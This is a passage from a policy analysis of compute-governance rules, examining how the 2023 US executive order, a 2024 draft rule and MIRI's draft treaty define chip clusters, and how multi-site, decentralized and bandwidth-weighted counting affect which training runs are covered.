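The main reason to split a cluster across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites a projection that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest US power plant. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would take some work. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also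 wary of very large contracts with one customer, whose bankruptcy could leave them with power lines nobody needs. Using several smaller sites in different grid regions eases all of these problems.

The companies' own accounts support this. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company built its second Fairwater data centre so far from the first because of the availability of land and power. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) explains that the company's plans for AI clusters outgrew its existing campuses, even counting undeveloped and neighbouring land. Meta's engineers then searched farther out for more sites until they had enough capacity for the region.

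Some customers have further reasons to use linked sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the product behind the 83 km link mentioned earlier. The cloud company WhiteFiber began selling it in October and is aiming it partly at customers who want their work to continue if one site fails, or who must keep data in a particular jurisdiction.

A clause against deliberate splitting would do little to bring large linked sites under a per-site test, because an owner with several sites usually has a sound commercial explanation for them.

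### Models trained across data centres

Google was training models across data centres by 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, on "superpods" of TPUs in several data centres. Google split the model among the chips inside each superpod and used data parallelism between superpods. The training was synchronous, meaning that all copies of the model merged their gradients at every step, and Google found its network fast enough for this. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with newer pods of 8,960 chips each.

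Neither report gives the number of sites or the distances between them. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used between 2 and 20 pods in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all on Google's New Albany campus. At 918 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, the pods would have had a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^20, so the run may have passed the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20. If 20 pods were spread evenly over four buildings, each building would have had about 4.1 × 10^19. If each building also counted as its own "datacenter", none would have passed the threshold with those chips alone.

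OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5 are less specific. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes a discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train on several clusters because the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". Engineers often use "cluster" for a single network, and one site can have several, so this doesn't prove that the chips were far apart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions only Microsoft Azure "supercomputers", in the plural. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* also quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply, which says a large job can occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid". That suggests separate buildings, probably in one region.

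There is strong evidence that leading developers have trained models across data centres, but not that they have done so over long distances. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, told Microsoft's news site that nobody had really needed to train across regions before, because nobody had reached the necessary scale.

### Current networks between sites

Companies are now building networks for these longer distances. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft says they can work together on one training job. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for its AI network, some of it new and some bought years ago for other purposes.

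Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect more than a million TPUs across several sites into one training cluster. For NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the limits are 80,000 in one data centre and 960,000 across sites, so reaching the larger limit would take at least 12 data centres. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

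| Company | What it connects | Distance | Announced bandwidth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta | About 1,100 km | Up to 400 Tbit/s, for its AI network | GeekWire, Lockwood |
| Meta | Pairs of data centre regions | Not stated | 16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s per pair | Meta |
| WhiteFiber | Two data centres | 83 km | 136 Tbit/s | Lagonsin |
| NVIDIA | Two data centres, in a test | 1,000 km | Not stated | Epoch AI |
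| Google | More than a million TPUs | Not stated | Not stated | Vahdat and Lohmeyer |

One terabit per second (Tbit/s) is 1,000 Gbit/s, so even the slowest of the announced networks has more than 1,000 times the order's 100 Gbit/s. These figures are advertised capacities, not traffic measured during a training run, but the scale of the investment suggests that the companies expect to use that capacity. In 2025, the link between one pair of Meta's AI sites had twice the capacity of the global network that Meta had built over the previous ten years.

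### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI has published the most detailed design for a long-distance training run. It asked whether a company could train one model with 10 gigawatts of power if no single location could supply that much. The design places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Together the sites hold about 3.7 million GPUs, with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 operations per second at 8 bits.

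The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites use ordinary data parallelism and merge their gradients at every step, without any of the low-communication methods. Epoch AI worked out the bandwidth as follows:

1. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. Epoch AI puts that size at about 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
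2. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites must finish each exchange in less than about 250 milliseconds.
3. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, so distance uses up only a tenth of that time.
4. The gradients come to about 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per parameter. One petabit is 1,000 terabits. A link of 6 petabits per second (6,000 Tbit/s) carries them in about 190 milliseconds, for a total of just under 220 with the delay.

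In the worst case, the run would take 105 days instead of 100. The delay would be shorter if the sites sent some gradients while still computing others, as is common practice.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. This is probably too low. The sites are 209 km apart on average, and Meta says that links longer than 150 km need amplification sites along the way, which would be large and need their own permits. Epoch AI allows less than $5 million for amplifiers on the whole network. It also doesn't list the optical transceivers that send and receive the light, and each end of each link would need about 7,500 of them at 800 Gbit/s. But even a network ten times as expensive as Epoch AI's estimate would add less than 2% to the cost of the data centres (about $90 billion) and the racks of chips (another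 $150 billion).

Low-communication training would make the network even cheaper. If the sites merged their copies of the model every 100 steps and again spent 5% of the time on exchanges, they would need about 50 Tbit/s, less than WhiteFiber's link already carries. But nobody has published a test of such methods with 23 copies of a model anywhere near this size.

The 2023 test would have covered every one of these data centres. Even the smallest, at 300 megawatts, has a peak of about 5.5 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. The government would have received reports of 23 separate clusters, each about 5 to 14 times the threshold, when together they formed a single machine at 200 times the threshold. It could have added up the reports if they all came from one owner, but the owner would not have had to report the fibre that made the sites one machine.

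The order allowed regulators to raise the threshold as chips improved, but they would also have lost most of the reports that way. At a threshold of 10^21 operations per second, a site with these chips needs about 545 megawatts to be covered. Only 3 of the 23 sites are that large, so the test would leave out the other 20, which have about 80% of the total capacity.

### Four linked sites below the threshold

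Smaller sites can fall outside the original threshold too. Suppose a company has four data centres in different cities, each with 30,000 H100-equivalents, connected in a ring by fibre links that each carry 5 Tbit/s in both directions. Each site peaks at 2.97 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, and the four together peak at 1.19 × 10^20.

With NVIDIA's Rubin chips, each site would need about 7,400 chips and 19 megawatts. Buildings of that size are common. According to Lagonsin, WhiteFiber suggests that existing city and telecom facilities with spare power and fibre could join shared clusters in this way.

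The links are fast enough for the four sites to train one model by conventional methods. Merging 16-bit gradients at every step requires about 3 Tbit/s per site, assuming 40% utilisation, 63 million tokens per step and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Together, the sites could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days, compared with more than three months for one site alone.

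Under the 2023 order, the company would have had four separate clusters, each at 30% of the threshold, so it would not have had to report any of them. Under the 2024 draft, the result depends on whether fibre between cities counts as "data center networking".

| Test | Clusters counted | Capacity of each | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | 4 | 2.97 × 10^19 | No |
| 2024 draft, if long-distance fibre qualifies | 1 | 1.19 × 10^20 | Yes |
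| 2024 draft, if it doesn't | 4 | 2.97 × 10^19 | No |

Engineers usually call a connection between distant sites a wide area network, as Microsoft does, and distinguish it from the network inside a data centre, which favours the narrow reading. But the equipment increasingly overlaps. Siman-Tov and Singh write that Google links its sites for very large training runs through Jupiter, the network that also connects chips to storage inside its data centres. WhiteFiber's two sites share one Ethernet fabric. Under the draft, Google's sites might therefore have counted as one cluster, WhiteFiber's as another and Microsoft's as several, although all three networks do the same job. The export formula of 2006 had a similar flaw. A drafter who wanted to cover linked sites could avoid the problem by leaving out the words "data center".

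### Boundary cases

A rule that keeps the location condition has to cover campuses with several buildings. Microsoft describes each Fairwater site as a single cluster, and Google's engineers speak of the campus as a computer, so treating each building as a separate site would divide machines that their owners designed as one. A limit based on property lines would depend on how the owner bought the land. A fixed distance is easier to apply. Meta uses different optical equipment for links of up to 3 km, up to 10 km and over 10 km, and at the longest range it has to combine many signals on each fibre and amplify them. A limit of 10 km would match that technical division, include nearly every campus and exclude WhiteFiber's pair.

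The rule would also need to specify how to measure the distance. If each building only has to be within 10 km of the next, a chain of buildings could stretch across a whole country and still count as one site. If every building has to be within 10 km of every other, a building in the middle of a row might be grouped with its neighbours on one side or the other, but not both. The rule could then count whichever grouping has the most capacity.

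Chips, buildings and fibre can also have different owners. WhiteFiber's chips are in data centres owned by QTS, and Zayo supplies the fibre between them. The 2023 order's reporting duty most naturally fell on the owner of the chips. But suppose three companies each keep 40,000 H100-equivalents in the same building, and each connects to a shared switch at 200 Gbit/s to reach the internet. Under a literal reading of the order's test, these machines form one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, even though no company possesses all of it and nobody can run a job on the whole. The simplest remedy is to count a link only if someone can use it to run one job on the machines at both ends.

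Links that are installed but switched off are harder to deal with. Dark fibre is optical cable that is in the ground but not in use, and Kryś and colleagues point to vast amounts of it across the United States. A rule that counted every fibre that could carry data would join most of the country's data centres into one cluster. If the rule counted only active links, an owner could turn a link off before the reporting date and back on afterwards.

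The capacity of a lit fibre can also change. In July, WhiteFiber (2026) reported 111 Tbit/s from tests that used only part of the fibre's capacity, and by October it was selling 136 Tbit/s over the same distance. A workable compromise is to count the speed supported by the transceivers and switch ports installed at both ends, even if they are switched off. Fibre without this equipment cannot be used for training, and installing it takes money and time. The 2024 draft's requirement to report clusters planned for the next six months would have given some warning of upgrades.

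Many slow links in parallel can carry as much data as one fast link. The company with four sites could build each 5 Tbit/s connection from seven channels of 800 Gbit/s, which total 5.6 Tbit/s, or from fifty of 100 Gbit/s. If the speed test applies to each channel, the 800 Gbit/s channels exceed the limits in both the order and the draft, while the 100 Gbit/s channels exceed neither. The choice hardly matters for training, because each site sends its gradients from thousands of chips at once and the traffic divides easily among many channels. Large operators already use parallel channels. Meta puts 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s on each pair of fibres, 51.2 Tbit/s in all, and adds more pairs when it needs more capacity.

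It therefore makes more sense to add up the speeds of all the links between two groups of chips. But 100 or 300 Gbit/s is a very low limit for a total. A large data centre that hosts websites could easily exceed it with its ordinary internet connections, so the drafter would have to set a much higher limit or relate it to the number of chips. A much higher limit could miss low-communication training, which can work over links of a few Gbit/s, as in Douillard's test across four regions.

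### The case for keeping co-location

The location condition has advantages despite these gaps. An owner can apply it with a list of the chips at each address. Without it, the owner would have to trace the connections between all its sites, and a large company might find that all its data centres count as one cluster. Meta, for example, runs a private network that joins its data centres around the world. The government would learn little from a report on one worldwide cluster about where the computing power was, and every new server would change the report.

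In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that splitting training across sites is less of a threat to oversight than some people fear. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing power for frontier models, even across several locations. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting them would take large construction projects that a government could notice.

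The first two points are persuasive, but the third is weaker. Microsoft reused fibre it already owned, and WhiteFiber's link runs over 12 strands of dark fibre, so linking two sites doesn't always involve digging. Transformer also notes that reinforcement learning could reduce the need for both large sites and new fibre. If regulators can easily track a dozen companies, they can also ask those companies about linked sites. The argument shows that oversight is still feasible, but not that a per-site test is the best way to do it.

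Companies' preferences also support the location condition. Epoch AI expects them to choose single large campuses where they can, because a run on one site is simpler and more reliable, and to split a run only when they can't get enough power in one place. It expects the sites in a split run to range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. With current chips, each of these sites would exceed 10^20 operations per second on its own. At that threshold, a per-site test mainly misses companies with several medium-sized sites. It still covers the largest companies' sites, though not the connections between them.

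The 2023 order used location to decide which machines to count together and to tell the government where they were. A rule could keep only the second use. The company with four sites would add up their capacity to find out whether the rule applied, then report the address and capacity of each site.

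## Do many small sites matter, and how does the 16-chip treaty definition treat them?

The linked sites discussed so far hold tens of thousands of chips each, but runs such as Covenant-72B have shown that sites with only a handful of chips can also train one model together. Small sites hardly matter for a rule like the 2023 executive order, which only required reports, because few companies would scatter their chips to avoid reporting. They matter much more for a ban on large training runs, since anyone determined to break the ban has a reason to avoid large sites.

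The most detailed proposal for such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. Its draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and it would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, each country would have to put every "covered chip cluster" on its territory in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

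### The covered chip cluster

A covered chip cluster is a group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or, since an amendment in 2026, more memory. Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are physically co-located,
- the bandwidth between their nodes adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or
- they are "networked to perform workloads together", at any speed.

An owner could avoid the 2023 order by failing to meet just one of its conditions, because the order joined them with "and". The treaty joins its three conditions with "or", so an owner can avoid it only by meeting none of them.

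| Chips | Covered by the 2023 order? | Covered by the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 H100s in one building, with no network | No | Yes, by location |
| 12 H100s in each of two cities, linked at 40 Gbit/s | No | Yes, by bandwidth |
| The same, linked at 1 Gbit/s and working on one job | No | Yes, by joint work |
| The same, linked at 1 Gbit/s and working separately | No | No |
| Four linked sites with 30,000 H100-equivalents each | No | Yes, each site on its own |

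The treaty's capacity threshold is also far lower than the order's. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and the order's threshold of 10^20 is about 6,300 times higher. One rack of 72 GB200 chips, a recent NVIDIA model, has about ten times the capacity the treaty allows. Because the treaty covers almost every rack on a campus, it makes little difference whether the campus is one site or several.

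The treaty measures capacity by total processing performance, the score used in the 2023 export rule. For newer chips, this score still depends on the number format. It takes four Rubin chips to exceed the threshold by the 16-bit score, but only two by the 4-bit score. The definition doesn't specify which score to use when they differ.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Their definition adds up the speeds of the links between nodes, which avoids the order's ambiguity about whether the limit applies to a port or a server. But it doesn't specify whether to add up the links across a whole network or only those between two nodes. If the total covers a whole network, about 420 home connections with an upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s would exceed the limit, which is clearly not the treaty's purpose.

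The definition's opening words, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit, have a similar problem. Read literally, they include any 17 H100s in a country, which would make the three conditions unnecessary. The notes to the treaty describe covered clusters as sets of interconnected chips, which is the more sensible reading.

The co-location condition can wrongly count separate chips as a cluster. If 20 research groups in one university building each own an H100, together they have a covered cluster even if they never connect the chips. Such an error would have more serious consequences than it did under the order. Countries would have 120 days to register each cluster's location, chips and interconnects, and would have to update the register every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are,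 in private hands, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

### The reasons for choosing 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip size mainly to match the training limits. They assume that 16 H100s run at 8-bit precision and achieve half their peak rate, which gives about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, a run takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. People could therefore do small training runs on unregistered chips, but a prohibited run would be impractical on a single cluster of that size.

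These times depend on the assumed precision and utilisation. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the same chips would need about 18 days and five years. If developers learn to train well at 4 bits, a cluster with the same processing score could reach 10^24 in about one year. The reasons given for the 16-chip line also omit the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models, which 16 chips would reach in about ten weeks under the original assumptions.

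Two years is a meaningful barrier because a very long run is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest worthwhile run by dividing one by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending. At today's rates, that is about 4.5 months. If the treaty slowed growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, it would be about two years. The 16-chip line therefore leaves no safety margin, because one permitted cluster could just about reach the ban's threshold within the longest run worth attempting.

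The second reason is that a 16-chip threshold would affect few ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, since Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could already be quite difficult.

They nevertheless accept that the threshold may have to be lowered, perhaps to eight chips. *Article II*, an earlier version of the definition on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains in a footnote that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. The treaty would let the head of the coalition's technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change could last no more than 30 days without the approval of the United States and China.

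Better algorithms are the main reason the 16-chip threshold might have to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, the requirement would fall 27-fold, and less than one H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. The treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, because any fixed threshold would otherwise soon become outdated.

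### Is the line too low?

Some critics argue that the treaty should allow larger clusters because the largest known training runs, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, have not caused a catastrophe. At 16-bit precision and half the peak rate, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to do that much computation. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, matching today's frontier models would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP. About 64 H100s could do that in 50 years, so the treaty could set its limit there if the aim is for an unregistered cluster to need that long.

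The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't address the treaty's training limit. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower than the largest known runs. Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so a 64-chip limit would make sense only if the training limit were higher too.

The main disagreement is over that training limit. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because they think models trained at that scale with current algorithms are not dangerous. They want a margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the goal as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising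 the risk of catastrophe, and acknowledges that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Larger models have operated safely so far, which is some evidence for a higher limit, but it is weaker evidence about what people could build at the same scale with algorithms developed over the next several years.

### The 2026 memory limit

MIRI changed the definition in April 2026. The original version's condition on joint work already covered small sites that trained a model together, but an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this "a sort of loophole" and announces a second size limit that an inspector can check at each site. The definition now also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in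 total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. In most low-communication training, each site needs room for a complete copy of the model, plus the gradients and the optimiser's records, which take up more space than the parameters. A model with two trillion parameters needs 4,000 GB for the parameters alone, so no site under the limit could hold it.

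Developers could instead train a smaller model on more text, but this uses computation less efficiently. For a given amount of computation, a model learns best from roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If a model is trained on more than that, a larger model would have reached the same quality with fewer operations. Developers could also avoid the memory limit by splitting one model between several sites, but compressing the intermediate results to fit slow links lowers the quality of training.

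The original limit on computing speed didn't control memory, because chips with the same speed can have different amounts of memory. MIRI estimates that, under the amendment, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. The extra sites may matter more than the extra cost, since each one needs equipment, power and people who know about it. Both figures come from a simulation, so they are less certain than the principle behind them.

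The memory limit will also apply to more legitimate owners as chips improve. A GB300 has more than three times as much memory as an H100, so an owner could keep only four GB300s outside a declared facility. Many people buy chips with large memories to run finished models rather than train new ones, but the limit applies to both uses.

### Could small sites add up to a frontier run?

Rahman's simulation indicates that sites below every proposed cluster threshold could together exceed the existing limits on training computation, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more replicas. It also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has yet collected from the open web.

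Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP. That seems right for the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the size of runs people have already done over the internet. For the largest runs, the result depends on how the penalty for using many replicas grows at scales nobody has tested.

Epoch AI sees the supply of chips, not bandwidth, as the main obstacle. It offers two comparisons to estimate how far internet training could grow:

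- **Folding@home.** At its peak, the volunteer project had 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the models of the GPT-4 generation.
- **Bitcoin.** The machines and buildings of the Bitcoin network are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of around one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The first comparison is probably generous, because Folding@home's scattered machines could not have trained a large model at that rate. In the second, people joined to earn money, and internet training projects have not yet offered comparable rewards.

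From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that internet training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were in late 2025, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. But at Epoch's own growth rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase only 2.8 years. This shorter growth period supports Epoch's view that internet training won't reach the frontier this decade. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, a gap that started at 1,000-fold would still be about 20-fold when internet training reached the top of the range.

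Rahman and Epoch AI disagree less than it seems, because they consider different actors. Epoch AI considers how much computing power volunteers and small companies are likely to gather, and expects frontier companies to build efficient data centres instead. Rahman considers what a well-funded developer determined to avoid the rules could do, and accepts that the extra cost makes this unattractive today. A strict ban would make it more attractive to some developers. It would also make chips harder to obtain, since the treaty's coalition would try to find existing chips and track every new one.

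The answer also depends on the limit. The table compares several limits and models with Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The estimate for the largest models of 2026 comes from the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* and is much less certain.

| Limit or model | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, monitoring begins | 10^22 | 0.02 |
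| Treaty, ban begins | 10^24 | 2 |
| EU AI Act, safety evaluations | 10^25 | 21 |
| 2023 order and California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| Largest models of 2026 (estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2,700 |

A training run over the internet would need to be only about twice as large as Covenant-72B to exceed the treaty's limit, but about a thousand times as large to match Grok 4. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore reassuring about whether internet runs will catch up with the frontier, but not about whether they will stay within the treaty's limit. Epoch AI also recognises that regulators who watch large data centres will be unable to control models below a certain size, because these can be trained over the internet.

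### What the 2026 runs add

The 2026 runs fit Epoch AI's view that chips are the scarcer resource. Late in 2025, Epoch AI put the largest training runs over the internet at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 20-fold a year would bring the record to about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, completed in March, fell well short of that, and in May Rahman still described it as the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods. If the estimate for the largest 2026 models is about right, the gap between internet runs and the frontier has grown. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

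Covenant-72B also doesn't directly test sites below the treaty's 16-chip threshold, because each participant needed at least eight B200s. At about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, eight B200s equal 18 H100s, so the treaty would have covered each participant on its own. It would also have counted all the participants as one cluster, because they were working on the same model.

A later run had a larger model but far fewer chips. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos began training a model with 100 billion parameters over the internet at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced, which is true of the number of parameters but not of the computation. The run used 48 GPUs in five data centres, together equivalent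 to about 15 H100s. At the reported 30% utilisation, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than eight years.

Orion-100B is good evidence both that slow links don't prevent training at this model size and that a project with few chips can't finish such a model in a useful time. Its 48 chips together are just under the treaty's limit on computing capacity, so the original definition would not have covered them even as one cluster. The memory amendment brings them under the definition because they have three times the permitted memory.

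Developers can train a model on many small machines, but this has so far produced only small models. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the total. Of the worldwide stock of about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, other owners held about 4.6 million, or about 45 times the capacity of a cluster at the 2023 order's threshold. Most of these chips already have paying users, so a project that wanted them would have to outbid those users or persuade the owners to join.

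## Would weighting chips by bandwidth count them better?

Under a cluster test, a chip counts in full if it belongs to the cluster and not at all otherwise. Bandwidth-weighted counting would still include chips with slow links to the rest, but count them for less than chips with fast links. Composite Theoretical Performance, the export formula of the 1990s, did something similar for processors with slow data channels.

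### Existing uses of bandwidth in a count

Several recent proposals include interconnect bandwidth in a measure of computing power. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a metering unit for AI hardware that combines five weighted properties: peak computing rate (0.35), memory bandwidth (0.25), memory capacity (0.20), interconnect bandwidth (0.15) and energy efficiency (0.05). With these weights, slow links make only a modest difference. In a weighted sum, a chip with no links that otherwise matched the reference would lose 15% of its score. In a weighted product, a hundredfold cut in bandwidth would halve the score. Such a unit may help buyers compare hardware, but it can't show whether two sites can train one model together.

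The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep separate totals for processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. Officials would presume against any export licence that pushed the total for China and other "countries of concern" above 5% of the US total on any of these measures. The bill would both cap countries' totals and limit each chip, although ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* presents it as a move away from country caps and towards chip limits.

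With separate totals for computing and bandwidth, officials don't have to decide how much computing a unit of bandwidth is worth. But adding up the bandwidth of individual chips doesn't show how their owners have connected them. Ten thousand chips scattered across a country would add as much to the bandwidth total as ten thousand in one hall. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June also sets criteria for single chips, including an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s. This is a fixed threshold, like the 600 GB/s limit of 2022, rather than a discount.

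Rahman's model comes closer to discounting for separation, because it multiplies the total computation by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how much less efficient training is when the hardware is spread out. The model estimates what a set of chips can do, but it doesn't determine which owners a rule covers.

### Two possible formulas

The following two schemes are deliberately simple and show what would happen if a rule compared a discounted total with a threshold. Neither comes from a published proposal.

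A **link-speed weight** uses only the capacity of each site and the speed of its connection to the others:

counted capacity = largest site + sum of (each other site × its weight)

weight = B ÷ B₀, up to a maximum of 1

B is the speed of the site's connection, and B₀ is a reference speed that the regulator chooses. The largest site counts in full because its chips have fast links to each other. Every other site counts in full if B is at least B₀, and in proportion to B if it is lower.

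An **efficiency weight** uses the results of training experiments instead:

counted capacity = total capacity ÷ L

L is the efficiency loss from training across separate sites. If those sites need 1.5 times as much computation as a single cluster to produce an equally good model, L is 1.5.

Export officials have used a weight of the second kind before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors in Adjusted Peak Performance "a rough approximation" of their performance relative to vector processors over a range of applications. The bureau acknowledged that real systems varied widely in efficiency, but using one rough figure kept the formula usable.

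### Eight sites with 1 Gbit/s links

Suppose an owner divides 120,000 H100-equivalents equally among eight sites. The chips have a combined peak of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 0.15 × 10^20 per site. Each site has a 1 Gbit/s connection to the others. The threshold is 10^20, as in the 2023 order.

| Method | Calculation (× 10^20) | Total (× 10^20) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site separately | 1.19 ÷ 8 | 0.15 | No |
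| Link-speed weight, B₀ = 100 Gbit/s | 0.149 × (1 + 7 × 0.01) | 0.16 | No |
| Efficiency weight, L = 1.5 | 1.19 ÷ 1.5 | 0.79 | No |
| Unweighted sum | 8 × 0.149 | 1.19 | Yes |

The two weighted totals for the same chips and cables differ by a factor of five. Weighting by link speed gives almost the same total as counting only one of the eight sites. Weighting by efficiency uses the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI infers from experiments with eight replicas, and gives a total much closer to the threshold.

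The choice of B₀ determines the first result. Only the reference speed varies in the table; the sites and their links stay the same. The figures for the two training methods assume 40% utilisation and 63 million tokens per step.

| B₀, Gbit/s | Where the figure comes from | Weight of the other seven sites | Total (× 10^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Merging 16-bit gradients at every step | 0.025% | 0.15 |
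| 300 | 2024 draft rule | 0.33% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2023 order | 1% | 0.16 |
| 25 | MIRI's draft treaty | 4% | 0.19 |
| 10 | Merging 4-bit values every 100 steps | 10% | 0.25 |
| 1 | The sites' actual speed | 100% | 1.19 |

The total passes 10^20 only if B₀ is about 1.2 Gbit/s or less. None of the limits drafters have used so far is nearly that low. To cover these sites, a regulator would have to choose a reference speed that ordinary business internet connections can reach, and the weight would then hardly discount anything.

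The number of sites also matters. The next table shows the same 120,000 H100-equivalents spread over more and more sites, each with a 1 Gbit/s link, and with B₀ at 100 Gbit/s. The efficiency weight is calculated on the assumption that L grows 1.5-fold with each eightfold increase in sites, as in Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-fold loss at 10,000 replicas.

| Sites | Link-speed weight (× 10^20) | Assumed L | Efficiency weight (× 10^20) |
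|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.20 |

If an owner splits one site into two, the link-speed weight cuts the chip count nearly in half. The efficiency weight falls much more slowly, and an owner with two sites stays above the threshold.

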